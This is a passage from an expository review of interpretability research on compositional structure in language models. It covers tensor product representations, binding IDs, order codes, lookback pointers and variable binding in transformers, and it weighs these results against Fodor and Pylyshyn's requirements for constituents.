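The researchers left the instructions and worked examples unchanged because they are the same in every prompt. In the parts of the prompt that varied, they replaced the vector at every token and layer with a TPR's output. GPT-OSS then generated its answer using these replacement vectors.

They tried role schemes in which each token's vector encodes only that token, and others in which it also encodes all the tokens before it. They defined positions either by counting or in task-specific terms, such as "second letter in the list x" or "adjective modifying the object". The best scheme for all six tasks used task-specific positions and included the earlier tokens. Each role in this scheme combines the position of the encoded word with the position of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the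 poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" as the subject noun relative to the verb, and the vector at "poet" contains "spy" as the subject noun relative to the object noun.

With this scheme, GPT-OSS did almost as well on the imitations as on its own vectors. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own vectors, its accuracy was 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the other tasks.

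How much this shows depends on the role schemes, which the researchers wrote by hand. Some are elaborate. In arithmetic, a number's role records whether it is negative and which operators have come up so far, and the Python task's scheme has 3,771 roles. DISCOVER can't penalize roles for being too rich. Suppose a network only records that M is second from the left. A bidirectional TPR can still imitate it perfectly by giving the same vector to every role that is second from the left, whatever its distance from the right. A good fit therefore shows that the scheme includes whatever information the network needs from its vectors for the task, but the vectors may contain less information than the scheme. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to know whether networks use some TPR, not which one. Counting words also did nearly as well as grammatical roles on the three sentence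 tasks, so these scores alone don't show that GPT-OSS was using grammar.

### Moving a part from one place to another

If a vector really is a sum of fillers in roles, one should be able to take out a single term and put in another:

network(Q M Z) − TPR(3rd: Z) + TPR(3rd: U) = network(Q M U).

The vectors marked "network" come from the network, and the fitted TPR supplies only the two terms that change. The edit alters every number in the vector, so it doesn't require the third letter to have its own location. Such edits worked almost every time in the letter networks that pack a whole list into one vector. On the period vectors, they worked nearly as well as the decoders allowed.

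In GPT-OSS one edit involves many vectors. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the researchers have to subtract "spy" and add "astronaut" at "spy" itself and at every later token, in a slightly different role each time, in all layers. They tried 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and on average GPT-OSS gave the answer appropriate to the edited input 0.903 of the time. Some of the kinds they describe in detail are

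| Edit | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number, as in turning −2 + 3 × −4 into −2 + 8 × −4 | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Change which function the program calls | Python | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Python | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Present tense | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | Present tense | 0.892 |
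| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | Present tense | 0.958 |

All but one of these are above the average, so some of the other kinds must have gone worse.

The edits that move a word or phrase are the most relevant to constituent structure, because they keep the filler and change its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtract "polite" as object adjective and add "polite" as subject adjective. GPT-OSS then answers as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving a relative clause takes many such changes at once. It can also require a verb to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS usually makes that change. GPT-OSS handles position when matching queries to keys and has no built-in vectors that label positions, so the edits can't just be overwriting a label that the engineers put there.

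When the researchers changed only the vectors at the word itself and left later tokens alone, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word from one role to another worked much less well. So a word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own position, while information about how the words are arranged is spread over the sentence.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits only shift words to the left or right. They used pairs of edits that make the same change to word order but different changes to grammar. One edit turns "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" into "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian". Another turns "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" into "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian". In both, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth.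 The vectors that the researchers added for each edit succeeded every time on that edit's own sentences and never on the other kind. If only word order mattered, they should have worked equally well on both.

The results were less clear when the sentences contained relative clauses and the adjective moved towards the front. In the present-tense task, these edits worked 98% and 100% of the time on their own sentences, and 39% and 61% of the time on the wrong ones. Word order probably explains part of this result. Still, grammar made a difference in all eight comparisons, quite unlike the results for the period vectors. The two findings are compatible because they concern vectors at different tokens, and a model has to find the subject to turn a sentence into the passive, but not to reach the end of it.

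### Pairs the fitted model has never seen

The results so far are all consistent with a code that adds up unrelated vectors for "Q in first place", "Q in second place" and so on, the kind of primitives that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. Subtracting one pair and adding another would also work on this code, and the equation about Q M Z and V M Z would still hold.

DISCOVER could even imitate it if there are enough dimensions, because the fitting process can then give each letter and each role a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The product has a single 1 in a different place for each pair, so W becomes a lookup table with an arbitrary entry for every combination, and the result is a TPR only in the formal sense.

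McCoy and colleagues rule this out by withholding some pairs when they fit the TPR. For instance, they fit it to lists in which C never comes third, then test it on lists in which C does. If the network builds "C in third place" from a reusable C and a reusable third place, DISCOVER can infer the pair's vector from lists with C in other places and lists with other items in third place. If the vectors for different pairs are unrelated, those lists provide no information about the missing one.

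They compare its score with a demanding baseline. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose that A in first place, C in third and D in fourth were all hidden. A method with no information about these pairs could still place M, Q and W correctly, which would leave A, C and D for the three remaining slots. Those letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a random guess would be right one time in six. With n hidden pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

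To validate the test, the researchers built two artificial networks whose codes they knew. One network's encoder was a TPR with random filler and role vectors, while the other's used an independent random vector for each filler-role pair. Both networks learned to copy lists almost perfectly. DISCOVER fit both codes equally well when trained on all the pairs, which confirms that a good fit alone is no evidence of reusable parts. When some pairs were held out of training, DISCOVER generalized well to them on the TPR but failed completely on the other code.

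It mostly succeeded on trained networks. In the letter networks, average scores were well above the baseline when several pairs were hidden, except for the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters. The period vectors passed in all seven language models, apart from the first layer in some of them. GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic. On the examples that the researchers used for tuning, two pairs were hidden, so the baseline was 0.5, and the scores were 0.43 for arithmetic, 0.94 for syllogisms and 1.00 for the other four tasks. It isn't clear why arithmetic is different. The fit may have had too little data, since there were only ten digits and three of them were missing from each position. Or perhaps GPT-OSS encodes a number differently depending on how it will have to use that number.

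Some of these results required a change to DISCOVER. For the period vectors, the basic version got none of the hidden-pair examples right. Adding a penalty that discourages the filler and role vectors from using more dimensions than they need raised accuracy to between 86% and 90%. The penalty applies only to the TPR, so it can't create regularities in the language model's vectors. The improvement shows that the basic version had settled on something like a lookup table, so the excellent fits to period vectors in the earlier experiments are weak evidence of reuse by themselves.

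The test has two limitations. The sentences followed rigid templates in which a word's grammatical role always matched its place in the word order, so we can't tell from the test which of the two the reusable role represents. Also, only DISCOVER was kept from seeing the hidden pairs, while the networks had seen such combinations in training. The test therefore shows that a network encodes familiar combinations in a regular way, but not that it would encode unfamiliar ones the same way.

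### Squares and colours

Another kind of evidence comes from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games, giving it only the sequences of moves. They found that linear probes could read from its vectors whether each of the 64 squares was empty, belonged to the player about to move or belonged to the opponent. The probes used 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, with no indication that the direction for "mine on D3" was related to the one for "mine on D4".

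Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treated the squares as roles and their three possible states as fillers. Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map from the model's vector of 512 numbers to a matrix B. It scores each combination of a square s and a state c by rₛᵀBf_c. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe was right 99% of the time, matching ordinary linear probes while using 57.5% as many parameters. The researchers also edited the board by swapping one product of a square vector and a state vector for another and mapping the change back into the model's vectors. The legal moves the model predicted then matched the edited board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares.

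The saving in parameters is less impressive than it looks because, as Lee and colleagues explain, a choice among three options needs only two directions. This means 128 directions could replace all 192 without the squares sharing anything, which alone cuts the number of parameters to about two thirds. They also trained a TPR probe on a made-up code in which every combination of square and state had its own random vector, and it too reached 99%. As with the artificial networks of McCoy and colleagues, this result shows that a TPR can fit a code that has no reusable parts.

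The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space were also its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar the square vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code. OthelloGPT's code therefore relates squares to each other in a way that a list of unrelated pairs would not. But this evidence concerns the roles. It doesn't establish that "mine" is the same reusable filler on every square, and Lee and colleagues did not hold out any pairs to test this. They claim only that the model's linear directions can be factored as a TPR, not that the model itself represents the board as one.

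### One structure behind several methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that a number of other findings about networks follow if networks use TPRs. They fit TPRs to small recurrent networks and to language and embedding models given sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student". They then derived from each fitted TPR what four familiar methods should find.

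*Analogies.* Researchers have long known that adding and subtracting vectors can complete analogies, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen. In a TPR, if two lists differ only in having 5 instead of 1 in second place, their vectors always differ by W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), because everything else cancels. Zhang and McCoy could therefore compute the difference from this formula, without running the network on the second pair of lists. The analogies they completed this way were at least as accurate as the usual kind.

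*Probes.* A probe for the subject of a sentence should be equivalent to unbinding. One subtracts b, applies an approximate inverse of W, unbinds the subject role, and compares the result with the vector for each word. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single linear probe that needs no training of its own. Probes built this way largely matched ones that the researchers had trained, and in the small networks both did badly at the same positions.

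Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to describe each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Zhang and McCoy built one with a feature for each filler in each role. It reconstructed the original vectors well, though somewhat less accurately than trained autoencoders did.

*Activation patching.* Zhang and McCoy gave language models the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and patched in vectors from the same prompt with "linguist" as the subject. They then repeated this with vectors computed from the TPR's prediction of the difference between the two subjects. Across all layers and tokens, the effects of the two procedures correlated at 0.9998 or higher in each of three models.

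This unification shows that TPRs are compatible with many findings, but it is weaker evidence that networks use them, because other codes would produce the same findings. If a network gave each filler-role pair its own unrelated vector and added these vectors up, analogies would still hold, linear probes would still work as long as the vectors didn't interfere too much, and swapping one subject for another would still change the answer. Only a test with hidden pairs can distinguish this code from a TPR. Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory test of this kind, in which their TPRs generalized.

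In their results, the TPR accounted for at least 60% of the variance in the three language models' period vectors, compared with over 90% in models designed to produce a vector for a whole sentence. Nobody knows what the remaining variance does in a language model, but it may be irrelevant to the sentence's structure. In one of the small recurrent networks, the TPR captured 83% of the variance and the decoder still gave the right answer every time.

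### Present and reusable parts

The first of the five requirements was that a system tokens the parts whenever it tokens the whole. These experiments don't find a separate copy of the vector for "polite" inside the vector for a sentence, so the requirement remains unmet on Fodor and McLaughlin's strict reading. On the weaker reading, a term in a sum is present if one mechanism in the system adds it separately and another responds to it separately. The edits are good evidence for the second condition, because GPT-OSS usually responds correctly when one term changes and the others stay the same, including when the same word changes its role.

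How networks build these representations is still open. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather without studying how feathers grow, and they don't claim that networks compute tensor products. An attention head could add the term by copying information about "spy" to the position of "poet", but a fitted TPR can't show whether such a head exists. It shows that changing the term changes the answer, but not which later components read the term.

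The evidence is stronger for the second requirement, that the same part makes the same contribution in different positions. DISCOVER can predict the vector for a word in a role that the word never filled in DISCOVER's training data, which would be impossible if the word's contribution changed arbitrarily from role to role. Fodor and Pylyshyn required only approximately the same contribution, and outside arithmetic the language models seem to meet that standard, at least for nouns and letters in fixed templates.

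The experiments don't show whether GPT-OSS has reusable codes for roles. In the scheme that fits it best, the subject relative to the verb and the subject relative to the object are two different roles, and DISCOVER learns a vector for each. These vectors may have something in common, since the passive task has 1,130 roles and each role vector has only 50 entries, so the vectors can't all be independent. But the experiments held out combinations of words and roles, never combinations of two positions within a role. GPT-OSS may therefore have a reusable code for "spy" but none for "subject", only a separate, unrelated code for the subject relative to each other position. That would be a smaller version of the problem with John-as-subject and John-as-object. It might do little harm in sentences with a dozen positions, but the number of such roles grows roughly with the square of the number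 of positions, and if clauses can nest inside one another, there is no limit to how many positions a sentence can have.

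## How do language models bind values to variables and entities?

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "Box A holds an apple. Box B holds a banana. What is in box B?" To answer, the model has to link each fruit to the right box, which is called binding. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) notes that theorists such as Gary Marcus have argued that neural networks can't bind values to variables.

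A tensor product would bind the fruits to the boxes inside a single vector. But a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so it could instead leave "box B" and "banana" in their own vectors and record that they belong together. That record must be in the activations, because the weights are the same whichever fruit the prompt puts in each box.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models tag the words that belong together. Box A and the apple would get one tag, and box B and the banana another. They called these tags binding IDs and suggested that a model simply adds them to the vectors for the words:

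vector at "box B" = box B + e₂

vector at "banana" = banana + a₂

Here e₂ and a₂ are two versions of the second tag, one for entities (the boxes) and one for their attributes (the fruits). When the question mentions box B, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches. Plain addition doesn't mix up the pairs, because each sum contains only one word and its tag.

In their main task, a prompt places two people in the capitals of two countries, such as France and Thailand, and asks which city one of them lives in. Their main model was LLaMA-30b. They began by replacing whole vectors. In the box example, they would replace the vectors at "banana" with the vectors at "cherry" from another prompt. The model then answered as if box B held a cherry and box A still held an apple.

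So the vectors at "banana" contain whatever links the banana to box B, though perhaps not as a separable tag. To isolate the tag, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples and subtracted the average vector for the first attribute from the average for the second. The particular countries should cancel out, which leaves a₂ − a₁. Adding this difference to the first attribute and subtracting it from the second should swap the tags without changing the countries. The researchers then measured how often the model's answers matched the original text:

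| Edit | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing, because making both edits restored the original answers. If the edits worked by damaging the vectors, making both should have been worse than making one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

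The tags also work across tasks. In a capitals task with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 0.71 and tags from a task about fruits to 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the capitals task's own tags. Tags from a task with longer attributes reached only 0.47.

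These tags can be more or less similar to one another, whereas labels in a computer program are either the same or different. Weighted sums of tags also work as tags, but when two tags are too similar, the model confuses the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt found this binding mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different one.

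Feng later developed a method for reading the tags and turning them into propositions such as WorksAs(Laura, physicist). According to the summary in Leshinskaya and Webb's *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks* (2025), the method was trained only on simple templates but still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The tags are therefore unlikely to be specific to one sentence pattern.

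### First, second, third

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags largely encode order of mention. They gave Llama2-7B and several other models prompts that list seven objects and the box each one is in. One prompt puts the coffee in box Z, the stone in box M and the map in box H, then four more objects in other boxes, and ends "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the name of the box in question and looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers, one direction sorted the boxes by the order in which the prompt mentioned them.

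Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for box Z along this direction. Each step should have changed the model's answer to the next item in the list. After one step the model answered "stone", and after two steps "map". Three steps should have given the coat, the fourth item, but the model answered "map" again. Four, five and six steps gave the expected answers. The model repeated "map" because each position in the list covers a stretch of this direction and the stretches vary in length, so steps of a fixed size can land in the same stretch twice or skip one.

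This order code is different from a word's position in the text. Putting filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list moves every box to a later position without changing the order of the boxes, and the value along the order direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler. This helps to reconcile the finding with an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt, who altered the position information attached to the stored vectors and saw little change in the answers. If a model has already stored "second" as part of the vector for box B, changing the position information its attention heads use won't erase it.

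Another result from Dai and colleagues makes the order code look less like a record of binding. They rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around", and the order codes of objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. So a matching order code means roughly that the bell and the box came up at the same point in the list, not that the bell is in the box. The model must get that relation from somewhere else.

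### Addresses and pointers

Dai and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't found the mechanism that uses the order code. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced such a mechanism from beginning to end, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each prompt was a short story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds. For the fruit prompt, the mechanism would work as follows.

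1. The model gives each box and each fruit an order code.
2. It copies the code for box B into the vector at "banana". This copy is the *address*. The same vector also contains the banana's own order code, "second fruit", which is the *payload*.
3. When the question mentions box B, the model copies the code for box B to the last token of the prompt. This copy is the *pointer*.
4. An attention head at the last token computes a query from the pointer, which matches the key computed from the address. The head then brings the payload, "second fruit", to the last token.
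5. "Second fruit" now serves as a pointer too. It matches the vector at "banana", and another head brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call steps like these *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the model puts one copy of a code next to information it may use later and another copy where it will use that information. This makes sense for a system that processes text from left to right, since the question hasn't appeared yet when the model processes "banana".

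The best evidence for the two-stage retrieval comes from an experiment on the last token. The researchers give the model the fruit prompt, where the right answer is "banana", but replace the vector at the last token with the one from a different prompt: "Box B holds a cherry. Box A holds a date. What is in box B?" If the substituted vector already contains the answer, the model should output "cherry". If it contains a pointer to the first fruit, the model should output "apple", which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

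In the drinks experiment, when the researchers substituted the vector in layers 34 to 52, the model gave the answer expected if the vector holds a pointer. That answer would be wrong in both stories, so it is hard to think of another explanation for it. When they substituted the vector from layer 56 on, the model gave the other prompt's answer in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

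Another experiment tested whether the pointer and the address come from a common source. The researchers swapped the vectors for the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34, before the model had copied their codes. The hypothesis predicts that this swap alone should change nothing, because the pointer and the address would both change and still match. When the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that the pointer changed but the address did not, the model picked the wrong drink, as the hypothesis predicts.

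Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. When a story says that one character can see what the other is doing, a further lookback seems to bring in information about the character being watched. They analyzed only cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results may not describe how the models fail.

### When the list gets longer

These stories involved only two containers. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of the list. It tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, two of them on ten tasks.

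They designed pairs of prompts so that different retrieval methods would give different answers. Suppose the original prompt puts an apple in box A, a banana in box B, a cherry in box C and a date in box D, and asks about box D. The other prompt lists the boxes as B, A, C, D, with an apple, a cherry, a banana and a date in that order, and asks about box A. The researchers take the vector at the last token of the other prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it into the original. The new answer depends on what this vector contains:

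| The vector contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | Banana |
| The paired word (box A) | Apple |
| A direct pointer to "cherry" | Cherry |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. In gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the vector indicated the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers fit none of the three mechanisms exactly but came from groups close to the indicated position, as if the model encoded position only approximately.

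The other two mechanisms compensate for this, and which one the model relies on more depends on word order. The model computes each vector only from the text up to that point, so in "Box B holds a banana", the vector at "banana" can contain information about box B, but the vector at "box B" can't contain information about the banana. The model can therefore find what is in box B by looking for the fruit stored with "box B". When asked which box holds the banana, it can't look for a box stored with "banana", so it uses a direct pointer to the box, which it must have worked out in an earlier step.

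To distinguish the direct pointer from the answer itself, the researchers substituted vectors from a second prompt whose answer didn't appear in the original. The model didn't give that answer when they substituted the vector from just before retrieval, but it did when they used the vector from the next layer. So the earlier vector contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

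Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a simple formula. The score of each group i is

score(i) = positional weight × a bell curve centred on the indicated position + lexical weight, if i is the group with the paired word + reflexive weight, if i is the group with the direct pointer.

The bell curve is widest for positions near the middle. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average when compared with those of gemma-2-2b-it, on a scale where 1 means that two probability distributions are identical. A purely positional model scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

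That comparison somewhat understates the positional mechanism, because the model that scored 0.44 put all its probability on one group. A model that also used only position, but spread its probability in a bell curve, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where in the group the answer was. Position is therefore still an important signal, but an imprecise one. In ordinary use the three signals also agree, so an approximate position and an exact match on "box B" can together give the right answer.

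Filler text makes the blurring worse. The researchers put filler sentences between the groups, and when the filler reached 10,000 tokens, positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened. The researchers suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

In an ordinary computer's memory, by contrast, the ninth cell is as easy to tell from the tenth as the first is from the second.

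### Binding learned from pictures

The mixture of mechanisms also depends on training. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, noticed that models trained on images as well as text can be better at finding information in text alone. On one such task, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for its text-only counterpart, Qwen3-8B.

To find out why, they trained a small transformer on descriptions of coloured shapes. A prompt might mention a red circle and a green triangle, state that the circle is item a and the triangle item b, and ask which item goes with red. The transformer learned to do this perfectly with up to eight shapes, but its accuracy on longer lists was 37.2%. The researchers then trained it on pictures of the shapes instead, and after that on a mix of pictures and text, still with no more than eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer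 written lists rose to 69.5%.

Tests using the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that the text-only model relied almost entirely on position. Training on pictures shifted it towards matching by content. The proposed explanation is that a picture has no standard reading order and image encoders are built to recognize a shape wherever it appears, so a shortcut based on position stops working.

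Pictures also take up many tokens, so the improvement might have come from exposure to a wider range of positions. Inserting meaningless tokens into the text helped, but only to 57.5%, while combining them with pictures gave 83.6%. Both the pictures and the wider range of positions therefore seem to matter. The mechanism that emerged also varied with the image encoder and the random seed, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how a transformer binds.

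Models do use position when the question depends on where things are. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed five vision-language models three squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. They swapped the vector at the last token, much as in the experiment with the drinks. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this vector contained the correct square's position in the row at layers 20 to 22, and its colour at later layers.

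This order code comes mainly from the vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors for the language model. The language model adds its own order codes to the tokens for the objects, but these play a secondary role. The encoder's code also extends to the background near the objects. Cui and colleagues trained probes to read an object's place from the tokens that covered it, and the same probes gave orderly results for the background nearby. In text, a fruit's vector contains its own address, but in a picture of a fruit bowl, some of the corresponding information would be in the tokens for the tablecloth. Strengthening the code across the whole image corrected up to 55% of the models' mistakes on photographs.

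### Learning to follow a chain

A harder version of the fruit prompt adds "Box C holds the same fruit as box B" and asks about box C, so the model has to follow a chain from box C to box B to its fruit. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch only on problems of this kind so that they could watch the ability develop.

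Each of their programs had 16 assignments and a final query. A variable was a single letter, and its value was either a digit or another variable, as in

b = 8, q = b, z = q, and then the query z.

Reaching the answer, 8, takes three steps. Programs required one to four steps and included other chains that didn't lead to the answer, some of which branched off the right one. The transformer, which had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, went through three phases as it trained on 450,000 programs.

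- In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy was about 12%, roughly chance.
- Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, its accuracy was about 56%. It mostly answered with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. This works surprisingly often because the programs favoured long chains, which tend to start early.
- From about step 34,000, accuracy rose quickly to 99% and eventually exceeded 99.9%, wherever the answer was and however many steps it took.

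Five further training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a theory of why binding develops late and suddenly in training. Early on, frequent surface patterns produce the largest corrections to the weights, and attention settles on tokens such as "=". The correction that teaches a head to attend to the right variable is proportional to the attention the head already gives that variable, which is close to zero. Learning therefore stalls until attention to the surface patterns weakens. In their small transformer, the corrections for variable names stayed small at first and then rose sharply.

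To find the mechanism in the trained model, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain, say from 8 to 3, and copied vectors from the altered run into the original one. In early layers, copying the vector at the digit's position made the model answer 3. In later layers, copying the vector at the "b" in q = b had this effect, then the one at the "q" in z = q, and finally the one at the query. So the model passes the value along the chain line by line. One attention head, the third in layer 8, took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model uses a similar code at each step rather than learning each step separately.

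Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. The vector at the right-hand side of each line contains both the name of the variable on the left and its value. They found ten components of the vector that encode the digit and 26 that encode the name, and swapped each set separately between programs. The model's answer changed as predicted in 92.17% of cases for digits and 87.08% for names. They also trained a model with a tenth of the possible letter-digit pairings left out. It handled the missing pairings about as well as the others, so it hadn't memorized a list of pairs.

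The trained model still uses the early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line of a program that takes more than one step, the model usually copies it directly to the end of the query in the first layer, without following the chain. Ordinary test scores don't reveal this because both methods give the right answer. But when the researchers varied program length from 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high for answers on later lines and fell sharply for answers on the first line in programs much shorter or longer than those in training.

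The model also followed chains of up to 13 steps with high accuracy, provided the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because if the programs kept their usual 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines, and so very few wrong digits to choose from.

Wu and colleagues also probed the end of each line for a complete table of variables and their values. The best probe recovered the whole table only 8.90% of the time. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But the query comes last, and a transformer's vectors can't depend on later tokens, so the model passes the 8 to the line q = b whether or not the query is about q. It must therefore also compute values for other chains, at least when a later query could depend on them. The probe results show that no single vector contains the whole table, but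 the table could still be spread across the lines.

### Whose memory is it?

Before most of this work, Gröndahl and Asokan (2022) argued in *Do Transformers use variable binding?* that transformers probably don't bind variables internally. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on tasks with one vocabulary and tested them with another. The models could copy or reverse strings of new words but failed completely to classify them. Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that transformers may use the input as an external memory instead of performing symbolic operations internally. They soon withdrew these results because of an error in their code, and posted a new version in March 2023.

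Later theoretical work reached different results on the same two kinds of task. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved that transformers can learn to classify strings of unseen symbols, but only with an enormous amount of training data. They also found that transformers can fail when they have to output an unseen symbol as the answer. Most of the binding experiments used familiar words and names, so they don't test how models handle unseen symbols.

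The idea of an external memory deserves consideration even without the withdrawn results. A transformer relies on the input to provide separate places for storing items, one per token. But the network itself produces what it stores there, and those contents go beyond the input. For example, the line q = b contains no 8 until an attention head copies one there, and swapping two binding vectors changes which object the model assigns to box B without changing the prompt.

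### Is a pointer a constituent?

A pointer represents something like "second fruit", and in a different prompt it would lead to a different fruit. Like a page reference, it indicates where to find the content without containing it, so on its own it isn't a constituent of the thought that box B holds a banana.

Pointers are compatible with classical structure, because classical machines routinely use them. A computer might store "A&B" as a record that contains the memory addresses of A and B. This machine still has constituents, since A and B are also in its memory and it can follow the addresses to reach them. Similarly, while the model works out its answer to the fruit prompt, "box B" and "banana" have their own vectors, and the pointer leads from one to the other.

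Binding does better than tensor products on the first of the five requirements, that a system tokens the parts whenever it tokens the whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a physical relation between the states for the parts. Having matching codes is such a relation, and both states exist at the same time. If the whole consists of the two vectors and the match between them, the model can't token it without tokening the parts, so Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that the constituents aren't there doesn't apply.

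It is less clear that this whole means what the sentence means. A match shows that two things go together, but Dai and colleagues found much the same match when the things are unrelated. The tasks also make each item's role obvious, since a banana can't contain a box. In "John loves Mary", either person could be the lover, and a shared tag wouldn't show which one is. The separate entity and attribute versions of Feng and Steinhardt's tags might show this, but their tasks never used the same word in both roles. The edits that moved phrases in GPT-OSS are better evidence on this point. However, in the symposium summarized by Leshinskaya and Webb, Idan Blank reported that some attention heads in language models capture who did what to whom, but that the models don't integrate this into their representations of whole sentences as people do.

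There is good evidence that fillers meet the second requirement, that a part makes the same contribution in different positions. One average difference between tags works for many countries, which it couldn't do if each country's code changed unpredictably from pair to pair. The codes for places in a list meet the requirement less well. The code for "ninth" is vaguer than the code for "first", and its effect depends on how many other items there are. The model also needs different mechanisms to get from the box to the fruit and from the fruit to the box, so a binding isn't a single fact that it can use in either direction.

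The literature uses the word "symbolic" in two ways, which complicates the third requirement, that operations respond to structure and not to content. Cui and colleagues apply it to order codes, which ignore what the items are. Buzeta and colleagues apply it to matching by content, which they contrast with the use of position. A classical system can go to the second cell or search for the cell marked "B". The search still ignores content in the relevant sense, because it works the same way for any mark, whatever it means. So a shift towards matching by content doesn't count against the third requirement.

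By this standard, retrieval mostly meets the requirement. The same tags work for shapes, fruits and capitals, and Wu and colleagues' transformer handled new pairings. But the transformer's first-line shortcut does not depend on what the variables mean or how the assignments connect them, and the fully trained model still uses the shortcut whenever it happens to give the right answer.

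## Do networks apply and reuse operations regardless of content?

The third requirement covers simple operations, such as looking up a value by its tag or place, and more complex ones, such as inferring A from A&B for any A and B. A transformer can meet it if someone chooses the weights for that purpose. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* describes a programming language for manipulating symbols, whose programs compile into transformers. The language can express any computation, and the task that motivated it uses meaningless symbols. This shows only what a transformer can compute, not what one will learn from data.

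### Completing a pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for content-free operations in ordinary language models. They used prompts like this one:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac

ptest ^ yi ^ ptest

ks ^ ixe ^

The first two lines follow the pattern A B A, so the model should complete the third with "ks". Other prompts followed the pattern A B B. The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so knowing which tokens usually occur together didn't help. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules. Llama-3.1-70B, the main model in the study, completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

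Yang and colleagues propose that it does this in three stages, each with its own set of attention heads.

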